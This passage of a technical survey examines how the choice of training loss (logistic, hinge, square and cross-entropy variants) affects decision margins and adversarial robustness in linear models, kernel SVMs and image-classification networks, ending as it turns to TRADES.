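Convergence is extremely slow. The loss shrinks like $1/t$, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only like $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but the gap only by about half. Halving the gap again would take a trillion steps. Developers who watch the loss on held-out data may stop early, because Soudry and colleagues show that this loss eventually rises if the maximum-margin boundary gets even one held-out example wrong. As the weights grow, the loss on that example keeps increasing, even while the margin improves.

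So hinge and logistic loss can lead to the same boundary if training continues indefinitely, but to different boundaries at any point where a developer would stop in practice. Soudry and colleagues note that adding a fixed penalty to logistic loss generally doesn't give a maximum-margin solution either, though they cite a proof by Rosset and colleagues that the penalised solution approaches the maximum margin as the penalty shrinks to zero.

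### Cross-entropy and the bias term

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that cross-entropy can give very poor margins. Their theorem concerns separable data that do not vary in some directions. Suppose that along each of several perpendicular directions $k$, every training example has the same coordinate $\Delta_k$. Let $\gamma$ be the best possible margin and $B$ the bias that gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to, with the weights scaled so that the closest scores from opposite classes are 2 apart. The resulting margin is at most

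$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2}+B^2\sum_k\Delta_k^2}}.$$

This is consistent with the convergence result, which the proof relies on. The usual way to include a bias is to give every input an extra feature that always equals 1 and treat $b$ as its weight. Gradient descent then finds the maximum margin in the enlarged space, which means minimising $\|w\|_2^2+b^2$. A standard SVM minimises $\|w\|_2^2$ alone, without penalising the bias. Soudry and colleagues had pointed out this difference but did not explore how much it could reduce the margin.

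A dataset with just two examples, a positive one at $(11,\Delta)$ and a negative one at $(9,\Delta)$, shows how small the margin can get. The maximum-margin boundary runs halfway between them, does not depend on the second feature and has a margin of 1. The table gives the boundary that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches.

| $\Delta$ | Weights | Bias | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −10 | 1 |
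| 1 | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | (1, −0.99) | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | (1, −0.10) | −0.001 | 0.995 |

All four classifiers give the two examples scores of +1 and −1, so the training results don't distinguish the classifiers. But in the second row, training has put half of the required offset on the second feature, because two terms of 5 have a smaller sum of squares (50) than a single bias of 10 (100). An attacker can flip the positive example by raising that feature from 1 to 1.2, even though it never varied in training.

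The table also shows a limit to Nar and colleagues' argument that the fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger $\sum_k\Delta_k^2$ can become and the worse the margin is likely to be. This would follow if $B$ stayed fixed, but $B$ shrinks as the sum grows. If the data keep their positions within the subspace, the margin approaches the best possible value as the sum goes to infinity. The margin falls furthest below that value when the sum is moderate and the classes lie far from the origin compared with the gap between them. In the example, subtracting the average input from both points before training removes the problem.

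Their remedy, differential training, applies the loss to differences between examples of opposite classes. For a linear model, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot(x_i-y_j)}\right)$$

over all pairs of a positive example $x_i$ and a negative example $y_j$. The bias and every constant coordinate cancel, and Nar and colleagues prove that gradient descent now converges to the SVM direction. The developer sets the bias afterwards. This is still logistic loss, which suggests that the trouble lies in the handling of the bias. An SVM that penalised $b^2$ along with the weights would have the same poor margin. Nar and colleagues themselves say that the problem is not peculiar to cross-entropy and that other well-known losses would probably fail too.

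They then turn to neural networks, whose last layer is a linear classifier applied to features the earlier layers compute. In a network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 using gradient descent with momentum, these features varied in only two dimensions. With Adam or batch normalisation, 20 of the 84 dimensions held almost all the variance. A large margin between the classes in these features doesn't guarantee a large margin at the input, because the earlier layers may magnify small changes. In their experiments, the logistic version of differential training failed for networks, so they replaced it with a squared loss that pushes the score difference in each pair towards 1.

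With this loss, a four-layer network correctly classified 94.65 per cent of test photographs of planes and horses, against 93.65 per cent for the same architecture trained with cross-entropy. PGD needed only small changes to fool the cross-entropy network but much larger ones to fool the network trained with the new loss, and the same was true of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of classes. The new objective also differs from cross-entropy in both the pairing and the squared loss, and the experiment doesn't show which one helped. Pairing alone is evidently not enough, since the pairwise logistic loss failed. Nar and colleagues also didn't test the network with a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking remains possible.

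### Matching the penalty to the attack

The penalty in an SVM has a second interpretation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagine an adversary who shifts the training examples to make the hinge loss as large as possible. They prove that training against this adversary,

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_*\le c}\;\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\bigr),$$

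is the same problem as ordinary regularised training,

$$\min_{w,b}\;c\,\|w\|+\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr).$$

This holds because hinge loss never has a slope steeper than −1, so shifts totalling $c$ can add at most $c\|w\|$ to the loss. The adversary reaches this maximum by applying the whole shift to an example the classifier already misclassifies, where the slope is exactly −1.

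The proof requires such an example to exist for every boundary, so the equivalence holds only for data that no linear boundary can separate. On separable data, the adversary may have to use part of the budget to move an example out of the flat region of the loss, and the penalty is then larger than the damage. The penalty is also larger than the damage with logistic loss, whose slope never reaches −1. The formula penalizes the norm rather than its square, but the two versions have the same solutions if the developer adjusts $c$.

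A more serious limitation of the equivalence is that all the training examples share one budget, whereas an attacker at test time can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets overly conservative, which is reasonable if the shifts represent noise but not if they represent attacks. The equivalence explains why a penalised SVM tends to be more robust, but it does not guarantee that any particular input is far from the boundary.

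The penalty uses the dual of the norm that limits the adversary, and this dual norm is also the denominator of the distance formula. Compare the weights $(3,4)$ with $(5,0)$. Both have an L2 norm of 5, so they incur the same L2 penalty, and an L2 attacker needs the same size of change against either. For an input with a score of 7, an L-infinity attacker needs a change of 1 against the first set of weights and 1.4 against the second, while an L1 attacker needs 1.75 and 1.4. A developer expecting L-infinity attacks should therefore penalise the L1 norm of the weights, which favours a few large weights. One expecting L1 attacks should penalise the L-infinity norm, which spreads the weight evenly and forces the attacker to alter many features.

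*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) tested the second recommendation on filters for spam and malicious PDF files. All the models used hinge loss but had different penalties, so the experiment isolates the effect of the penalty. The attacker tried to change as few words in an email or insert as few keywords into a PDF as possible, which makes this an L1 attack. The SVM with the L-infinity penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew, and the effect of the penalty was large enough to matter in practice.

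However, matching the norms does not always produce the best classifier for new data. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) derived bounds on the robust error of linear models under L-infinity attacks. When only a few features determine the label, the bounds favour the matching L1 penalty, especially against larger perturbations. When most features matter but each input has only a few nonzero entries, they favour L2.

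Gradient descent itself tends towards a large L2 margin, which may be the wrong margin for the expected attack. In simulations with L-infinity perturbations, Tsilivis and colleagues found that gradient descent generalised worse than coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time and tends towards a small L1 norm. Both algorithms minimised the same loss over the same family of linear functions.

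### Logistic regression and SVMs under attack

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) attacks several classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using changes with an L2 norm of up to 5 on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each type of model has a weakly and a strongly regularised version. In the settings below, a larger $C$ means weaker regularisation.

| Classifier | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
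|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $C=10$ | $C=1$ |
| Linear SVM | $C=100$ | $C=0.01$ |
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | $C=100$ | $C=1$ |

For every type of model, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and was less vulnerable. The regularisation settings differ by a factor of 10 for logistic regression and 10,000 for the linear SVM, so comparing one model from each row could easily reflect the regularisation rather than the loss. Using the same $C$ for both wouldn't solve this, because hinge loss has twice the slope of logistic loss near the boundary.

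Smaller gradients do not themselves make the linear models more robust. Shrinking all the weights and the bias shrinks the gradients without moving the boundary, so strong regularisation must also have changed the boundary's direction or position. The extreme cases show how. Under a very heavy penalty, all scores are close to zero and every example has about equal influence on the weights, with either loss. If the classes are the same size, the weights then point from one class's average to the other's. Under a vanishing penalty, on separable data, both losses give the maximum-margin direction. The losses therefore agree at both extremes, and a heavily penalised SVM can be more like a heavily penalised logistic regression than like an SVM with a different penalty. A fair comparison would vary the penalty over its whole range for each loss and plot robust accuracy against ordinary accuracy.

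Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, attacked logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network with three hidden layers. On emails represented by word frequencies and on images of digits, both linear models were much easier to evade than the network. When the email features recorded only whether each word was present, the network became the least robust. The differences between model families thus depended on the features, and the experiments provide little evidence about the choice between logistic and hinge loss.

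Their attack also makes the two losses hard to compare. The attacker minimises the model's score plus a term that grows with the size of the change. Multiplying a model's weights by ten makes each step lower the score ten times as much, so the attacker makes larger changes and evades the classifier more often, even though the boundary is in the same place. Any difference between logistic regression and the SVM could therefore come partly from the scale of their scores, which depends on the loss and the regularisation penalty. An attack with a fixed limit on the size of the change avoids this problem.

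### Kernels

A kernel SVM replaces each input $x$ with new features $\Phi(x)$, often infinitely many, and fits a linear classifier to them. The boundary is flat in the new feature space but curved in the original one. The training algorithm uses only the kernel $k(x,x')$, which equals the dot product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$, so it never has to compute the features themselves. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}$, where $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance.

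The SVM's margin is now a distance in feature space, where the attacker cannot move freely. Dividing the score by $\|w\|$ no longer gives the boundary distance of an input, but it does lead to a lower bound. A lemma by Xu and colleagues limits how far $\Phi(x)$ can move when $x$ changes by a given amount. For the Gaussian kernel, an input change of L2 size $r$ moves the features by $\sqrt{2-2e^{-\gamma r^2}}$, which is at most $r\sqrt{2\gamma}$. The boundary distance is therefore at least

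$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\|w\|}.$$

With $\gamma=0.01$, the value in the experiment on 8s and 9s, an input 0.2 from the boundary in feature space is at least 1.4 from it in pixel space. With $\gamma=1$, the guaranteed distance is only 0.14. Two SVMs with the same loss can therefore also differ in this guarantee because of their kernel widths. Xu and colleagues' equivalence also weakens, because the Gaussian kernel makes any training set separable in feature space, and for separable data the penalty is only an upper bound on the harm an adversary can do in that space.

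Nar and colleagues cite early work by Goodfellow and colleagues in which SVMs with Gaussian kernels were about as accurate on adversarial examples as on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues credited the kernel's nonlinearity, but Nar and colleagues object that SVMs and neural networks also differ in their loss and training procedure, either of which could explain the result. Gradient masking could explain it too. Far from all the training examples, every kernel value is close to zero, so the score flattens out at $b$ and its gradient almost disappears. A gradient attack can stall there, as it does on an overconfident network. The lower bound above is one of the few checks that do not depend on the attack succeeding.

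## Changing only the loss in a neural network

Hu and colleagues trained image classifiers with cross-entropy and with square loss, keeping the architecture and data the same. They also proved a theorem about the decision boundary that square loss produces.

### A guaranteed margin for square loss

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\max(0,\,W_r\cdot x).$$

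Gradient descent adjusts only the hidden weights $W_r$, using square loss and a penalty on the squared weights, while the output weights $a_r$ stay fixed at +1 or −1. Every input has length 1. The two classes can occupy regions of any shape, as long as the regions are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Hu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta-C_1e^{-C_2n}$ for $n$ training examples, the network makes no errors and its decision boundary is at least a distance $C>0$ from every possible input of either class. A wider network makes $\delta$ smaller.

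The assumptions are strong. The network's width must grow polynomially with $n$. Networks this wide behave like a kernel method with a kernel that barely changes during training, whereas practical networks learn their own features. The data must also cover both regions without sparse areas, and the complexity of the trained function must stay below a constant however large $n$ becomes. Hu and colleagues note that a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant can replace the complexity condition.

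Much of this guarantee comes from that last condition. Suppose every score in the two regions is at least ½ in absolute value and the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of L2 distance. Then the boundary can't come within $1/(2L)$ of the data. Square loss helps by holding the scores near +1 and −1, but a cross-entropy network that met the same two conditions would have the same guarantee. The theorem therefore doesn't show that cross-entropy gives a worse margin. It also gives no value for $C$, and the corresponding L-infinity guarantee is only $C/\sqrt d$, where $\sqrt d$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

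To compare the losses directly, Hu and colleagues trained small networks on 200 points from two spirals. Square loss gave the widest margin in almost every example they show. However, they chose each network's weight penalty using validation data, and the penalty for square loss was ten times larger than for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also did better with a penalty than without one in every example, so regularisation clearly mattered here too.

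### Square loss on photographs

For problems with more than two classes, Hu and colleagues represent each class $k$ by a vector $v_k$, placing the vectors as far apart as possible on a sphere. Training minimises $\|f(x)-v_y\|_2^2$. They trained each network five times on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Apart from the loss, they varied only the learning rate and batch size, choosing the better of two settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2 out of 255 brightness levels, and PGD took 100 steps.

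| Data and network | Loss | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.15 | 8.81 | 2.74 |
| | Square | 95.04 | 30.53 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-10 | Cross-entropy | 93.94 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| | Square | 95.02 | 37.47 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 79.82 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| | Square | 78.91 | 13.76 | 3.67 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.89 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
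| | Square | 79.65 | 6.48 | 2.73 |

Square loss seems to add 21.7 percentage points of robust accuracy to ResNet-18 under PGD, but only 1.4 points under AutoAttack. For the wide network WRN-16-10 on CIFAR-10, the gain falls from 36.4 points to 5.0. So about 94 per cent of the first gain and 86 per cent of the second came from PGD's weakness as an attack. AutoAttack is stronger in general, so it lowers the cross-entropy figures too. But on CIFAR-10, PGD overstates the accuracy of the cross-entropy networks about threefold and that of the square-loss networks about sevenfold, which suggests that square loss masks gradients.

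Maximising the square loss can push an image deeper into its own class, so Hu and colleagues tried three other objectives for the attack. The PGD figures come from the one that usually worked best. It converts the network's outputs into class probabilities, exponentiates and normalises those again, and then maximises cross-entropy. This may still be a poor choice. If the network gives the true class a probability of 1 and each of the nine others 0, the second conversion turns these into 0.23 and 0.085 respectively. The attack then pushes the image equally towards all nine wrong classes, even when one is much closer than the rest. AutoAttack includes a search that targets wrong classes one at a time.

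The remaining gain is probably not due to the random seed, because the AutoAttack figures for ResNet-18 have standard deviations of 0.09 for cross-entropy and 0.50 for square loss. But the gain is small in practice. When the limit on the attack rises to 4 brightness levels, fewer than 0.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images are still classified correctly with either loss. AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on each network's robustness, so the true gap between the losses could be larger or smaller.

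Testing with random noise checks robustness without relying on gradients. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 on pixel values between 0 and 1, ResNet-18 classified 70.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly after training with square loss and 69.7 per cent after cross-entropy. For WRN-16-10, the figures were 60.9 and 56.6 per cent. These results also favour square loss, but random noise is much easier to withstand than an attacker who searches for the most damaging change to the image.

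The better evidence comes from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and fits it to the resulting images. Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, using attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

| PGD steps in training | Loss | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 86.87 | 37.08 |
| 3 | Square | 87.31 | 40.46 |
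| 7 | Cross-entropy | 84.50 | 41.88 |
| 7 | Square | 84.52 | 44.76 |

Square loss improves robustness by about 3 points in both settings without reducing ordinary accuracy, and the gain persists under AutoAttack. However, Hu and colleagues also changed the training attacks for the square-loss networks, generating them from the angle between $f(x)$ and $v_y$, so part of the gain could be due to better adversarial examples. Increasing the number of steps from 3 to 7 improved robustness more than changing the loss did, but lowered ordinary accuracy by over 2 points.

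Square loss had a clearer effect on the information in the outputs. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between ResNet-18's confidence and its accuracy was 0.028 with cross-entropy and 0.0097 with square loss. Someone querying the square-loss network would get a better estimate of how often its predictions are right.

### Neural collapse under different losses

The loss may matter less than expected, partly because several losses drive a network towards the same final arrangement of features. Near the end of a long training run, the last-layer features of all the training images in a class gather at a single point. The points for different classes end up equally far apart, and as far apart as possible. Papyan and colleagues discovered this pattern, called neural collapse, in networks trained with cross-entropy.

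*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You et al., 2022) extends the theory to label smoothing and focal loss. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$ by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the true class's probability. With $\gamma=2$, this reduces the loss on an example at $p_y=0.9$ to a hundredth of its cross-entropy, so training concentrates on harder examples.

Their proofs treat the features of each training image as free variables, as though the earlier layers could map any image to any features. Cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss all treat the wrong classes alike, so for a given total lead of the correct class over the wrong ones, the loss is lowest when the wrong classes have equal scores. Weight penalties stop the features from growing without limit. The best arrangement of the class centres is then symmetrical, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them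 is $-1/(K-1)$. For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. Earlier work had found the same arrangement for square loss, and Hu and colleagues built it into their label vectors $v_k$.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the four losses gave largely identical test accuracy when the network was large enough and trained for long enough. They attribute the differences reported elsewhere to training that stopped short of the optimum. These findings concern ordinary accuracy, and they leave robustness to future work. The findings may not carry over to robustness, because two networks can map every training image to the same features and still differ in how far those features move when an image changes slightly.

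In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes through the data, long enough for collapse to appear. Small adversarial changes to the images then destroyed the collapsed arrangement. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class, these small pixel changes moved the features almost exactly to that class's centre, even though the centres were as far apart as they could be in feature space.

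Adversarially trained networks collapsed too, with clean and attacked images gathering around the same centres, although more loosely. But TRADES, another robust training method, produced much less collapse while fitting the training data equally well. So collapse occurs in both fragile and robust networks, and a network can be fairly robust without much collapse. Su and colleagues used cross-entropy for all their ordinary training, so they did not test whether collapse under another loss withstands attack better.

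Classifying attacked images by the nearest class centre in the early layers of ordinary networks gave significant accuracy, even though the images fooled the full network. Much of the damage therefore seems to happen in the later layers, where small differences in the features grow into a change of class.

### Robust networks that gradient descent does not find

Gradient descent may contribute more to the fragility of ordinary networks than the choice among common losses does. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one that fits the data exists.

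Frei and colleagues train a network with one hidden layer on data that come in $k$ clusters, each with a single label. They use logistic or exponential loss and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The cluster centres lie at a distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, with Gaussian noise around each centre. The classes are far apart, and there is a network of this kind that an attacker can fool only with an L2 change of order $\sqrt d$.

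For a linear classifier, logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin boundary. Earlier results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky say something similar about these networks. Once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the parameters $\theta$ converges to a stationary point of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every example}.$$

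In the linear case, short weights mean that the decision boundary is far from the data. With a hidden layer, $\theta$ contains the weights of both layers, and a short $\theta$ no longer implies this. Frei and colleagues prove that a network at any such stationary point classifies new data well but can be fooled by input changes much smaller than $\sqrt d$. The change that fools it depends only on the data distribution, so an attacker can reuse it against other inputs and other networks.

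Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent step by step on similar data, with the output weights fixed so that half of the hidden units can only raise the score and half can only lower it. They found that training moves a score-raising unit's weights towards every positive example that activates it. The positive clusters all have the same label, so these updates add up, and the unit's weights end up close to a multiple of the average of the positive centres. The score-lowering units similarly learn the average of the negative centres.

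It is easy to calculate why this is fragile. Let half of the $k$ clusters be positive, with centres $\mu_j$ at exact right angles, and scale the network so that its score is

$$f(x)=\max\Bigl(0,\sum_{\text{positive}}\mu_j\cdot x\Bigr)-\max\Bigl(0,\sum_{\text{negative}}\mu_j\cdot x\Bigr).$$

An input at a positive centre has a score of $d$. The attacker subtracts $\mu_j/k$ for each positive cluster and adds $\mu_j/k$ for each negative one. Each of these $k$ shifts lowers the score by $d/k$, so the total reaches zero. The shifts are at right angles to each other, so their combined length is only $\sqrt{d/k}$. Li and colleagues' simulation uses $d=3072$ and $k=10$, which gives a length of 17.5, whereas the midpoint between a positive and a negative centre is 39.2 from either one. A more robust network would give each cluster its own unit, with a threshold that blocks small shifts along the other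 centres.

The formal result requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$. For ten clusters, that means about ten billion features if the hidden constant is 1, far more than the simulation had. Li and colleagues say that their conditions may be stricter than necessary, and the simulated network learned averages despite violating them.

Changing the labels was enough to make the network robust. When Li and colleagues labelled each example with its cluster and trained a $k$-class network on ordinary cross-entropy, gradient descent learned the clusters separately. Subtracting the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones then gave a two-class classifier that withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible up to a constant. So cross-entropy does not rule out a robust network. Detailed labels do not guarantee one either. Li and colleagues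 also construct a $k$-class network with almost zero cross-entropy that is as fragile as the averaging network, so robustness here depends on which solution gradient descent finds as well as on the labels.

They found the same pattern in real images. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on all ten class labels. The network trained on ten labels was more robust on the two-group problem. Similarly, a network trained on all ten handwritten digits was more robust at distinguishing odd from even. The evaluation used only PGD, so gradient masking could account for some of the difference.

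Neither set of proofs covers hinge or square loss. Hu and colleagues' margin theorem doesn't show whether square loss avoids averaging, because it guarantees only a positive distance, and $\sqrt{d/k}$ is also positive.

### Losses that spread the classes apart

Some researchers have designed losses to separate the classes more firmly. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes one by Wan and colleagues, the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss. In its simplest form, each class has a trainable centre $\mu_i$, and the score of class $i$ is $-\|z-\mu_i\|_2^2$, where $z$ is the vector of last-layer features. During training, the loss subtracts a constant $m$ from the true class's score before computing cross-entropy. To reach the same loss, the squared distance from the features to the true centre must then be smaller by $m$.

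Pang and colleagues object to this loss and to ordinary cross-entropy for the same reason. Both depend only on the differences between scores, so training can keep lowering the loss by moving features outwards, and the features of a class end up thinly spread. They argue that a network needs many examples close together in feature space to learn robust predictions there. A related method, centre loss, adds a penalty on the distance to a trainable class centre, but it cannot work alone, because the features and centres would all shrink to zero. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss therefore fixes the centres $\mu_i^*$ before training, as far apart as possible, and drops cross-entropy altogether:

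$$\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y^*\|_2^2.$$

The loss that Pang and colleagues propose is very close to the square loss that Hu and colleagues tested, with the class centres as the label vectors $v_k$. A single setting controls how far apart the centres are. Pang and colleagues report much better robustness than with cross-entropy for little extra computation, including under attacks adapted to their loss.

Pang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 55 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network trained with this loss, but Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack to lower the estimate to about 43 per cent. A different model by Pang and colleagues lost all its accuracy in the same tests. Some of the first network's remaining accuracy may be due to adversarial training, which Pang and colleagues combined with their loss in some experiments.

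There is also a general reason to doubt that widely spaced centres help. If a developer doubles the distance between them, the network can match the new centres by doubling the weights that produce its features, and the same change to an image would still cross the decision boundary.

A loss can target distances in the input instead. For a linear classifier, the boundary distance is the score gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient. Applying the same formula to a network gives the estimate

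$$\frac{f_y(x)-f_i(x)}{\|\nabla_x(f_y-f_i)(x)\|_*}$$

for each wrong class $i$, and large-margin training for deep networks penalises estimates that fall below a chosen target. Scaling up the scores no longer helps, because the numerator and denominator grow together. But the estimate is exact only if the scores are linear between $x$ and the boundary. A network can also satisfy the loss by flattening its scores close to the training images and letting them fall steeply a little further out, which would mislead a gradient attack as well.

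Researchers continue to use PGD results to justify new losses. In *Effects of Composite Cross-Entropy Loss on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a team at Furtwangen University trained ResNet-50 to recognise seven surgical tools and added to the objective a second cross-entropy term whose target is 1 for every class. They report that robustness rose by up to 31 per cent, while accuracy fell slightly in most configurations. Robustness also varied when they repeated the same training.

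The new term is label smoothing in another form. Adding $w$ times the second term to ordinary cross-entropy gives

$$-\log p_y-w\sum_{i}\log p_i,$$

which is a multiple of cross-entropy with a target of $(1+w)/(1+Nw)$ for the true class and $w/(1+Nw)$ for each of the others. With seven classes and $w=0.1$, the targets are 0.65 and 0.06. Ma and colleagues found that label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD but not under their stronger attack, so the gain on surgical tools could well disappear under AutoAttack.

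## Losses that account for the perturbation during training

Most of the losses compared so far judge a network on its training inputs as they stand. Adversarial training uses the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce. With a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of each change, it minimises

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \phi\bigl(y_i f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr).$$

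Logistic and hinge loss never rise as the score margin grows, so with either loss the attacker does best by making the score margin as small as possible. For a linear classifier, this lowers every score margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i\phi\bigl(z_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr).$$

Xu and colleagues studied an adversary with one budget shared across all the examples, which put the norm of the weights outside the loss. Here each example has its own budget, which moves the norm inside. If an example lies closer to the boundary than $\varepsilon$, the quantity in brackets is negative and scaling up the weights increases the loss on that example, so training has to move the boundary instead.

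Neural networks have no such formula, so developers usually run a few steps of PGD on each training input. PGD may miss the worst change, and Brau and colleagues point out that training then minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can therefore lower the objective by making the worst change harder for PGD to find.

The formula does not specify the surrogate $\phi$, and the choice affects the results. Hu and colleagues gained about 3 points of robust accuracy by using square loss instead of cross-entropy.

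### Why convex losses can fail under attack

The adversarial error at radius $\varepsilon$ is 100 per cent minus the robust accuracy. A surrogate loss is consistent for adversarial error if, for every sequence of models whose surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the adversarial error also approaches its own lowest possible value. Without an attacker, cross-entropy, hinge and square loss are all consistent for ordinary error if the model family includes every function.

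In a problem with two examples on a line, the positive one sits at 0, the negative one sits at 1, and the attacker can move either by up to 0.6. Both can reach any point between 0.4 and 0.6, so no classifier can classify both correctly under attack. The lowest possible adversarial error is 50 per cent, which a classifier achieves by always predicting the same class.

| Classifier | Score | Adversarial error | Worst-case logistic loss |
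|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | $1$ | 50% | 0.813 |
| Boundary halfway | $0.5-x$ | 100% | 0.744 |
| Boundary halfway, smaller scores | $0.1(0.5-x)$ | 100% | 0.698 |

Minimizing the loss favours the two classifiers that the attacker can always fool. The attacker can move both examples to 0.5, where the score is $s$, so the average loss is at least $\tfrac12\phi(s)+\tfrac12\phi(-s)$. Because $\phi$ is convex, this is at least $\phi(0)$, which is 0.693 for logistic loss. A score of zero everywhere reaches this minimum. The halfway classifier $c(0.5-x)$ has a loss of $\phi(-0.1c)$, which approaches the same minimum as $c$ shrinks towards zero, but its adversarial error stays at 100 per cent.

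Without the attacker, the halfway classifier classifies both examples correctly, and shrinking its scores raises the loss. The failure comes from the overlap between the two perturbation balls, where each point gets a single score but could have either label.

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, credits Bao, Scott and Sugiyama with first showing that convex surrogates are not calibrated for adversarial error for linear models. Meunier and colleagues proved in 2022 that no convex surrogate is consistent under attack. Zhong shows that, under mild assumptions, convex losses have no useful bound on adversarial error in terms of the worst-case surrogate.

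### Surrogates with guarantees

The ρ-margin loss avoids the problem by giving up convexity:

$$\phi_\rho(z)=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\,1-z/\rho)\bigr).$$

This loss is 1 for every wrong prediction and 0 once the score margin reaches $\rho$. In the two-example problem, the classifier that scores zero everywhere and the halfway classifier now both have a loss of 1, while the one that always predicts positive with a score of $\rho$ has a loss of ½, so the loss ranks the classifiers correctly.

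Non-convexity alone is not enough. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^z)$ is not convex, but its values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to 1, so its average in the example is ½ whether the classifier picks one class or gives every input a score of zero. The halfway classifier can therefore again get arbitrarily close to the minimum. Zhong's negative result also applies to this loss.

The guarantees for non-convex losses hold only under certain conditions. Bao and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for calibration with linear models. Awasthi and colleagues extended the analysis to nonlinear models and found that calibration no longer implies consistency, because calibration is defined one input at a time, whereas under attack the losses at neighbouring inputs depend on the same scores in the region between them. They therefore needed further conditions to guarantee consistency.

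Consistency also describes a limit that no training run reaches. Zhong instead bounds how far a model's adversarial error can be from the best in its family, given how far its surrogate loss is from the best. The bounds include a term for how much worse a single function must do across all inputs than functions chosen separately for each input. In the example, each input can be protected perfectly by some classifier, but no classifier protects both, so this term is ½ for adversarial error. If the term is large for the surrogate, the bound may allow a large gap in adversarial error even when training has minimized the surrogate loss. Zhong obtains stronger results when the more likely label's probability exceeds one half by at least a fixed amount at every input.

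Logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is at least 0.693 on every wrong prediction, so the adversarial error is at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.693. An average of 0.1 guarantees an error of at most 14.4 per cent on the data used to calculate it, provided the calculation finds the worst changes. Convexity can therefore do harm only if no model in the family has a worst-case loss close to zero, either because the classes come within $2\varepsilon$ of each other or because the family is too limited. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) cites empirical work which found that the classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are separable. On such data, the limits of the family seem the likelier cause of failure.

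The ρ-margin loss is also hard to train with because it is flat for every wrong prediction, so its gradient is zero on the examples that most need correcting. Cross-entropy may well produce a better model in practice, despite its weaker guarantee.

### TRADES and smooth adversarial losses

Zhang and colleagues published TRADES in 2019, starting from the observation that adversarial error is the sum of two errors:

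$$\text{adversarial error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

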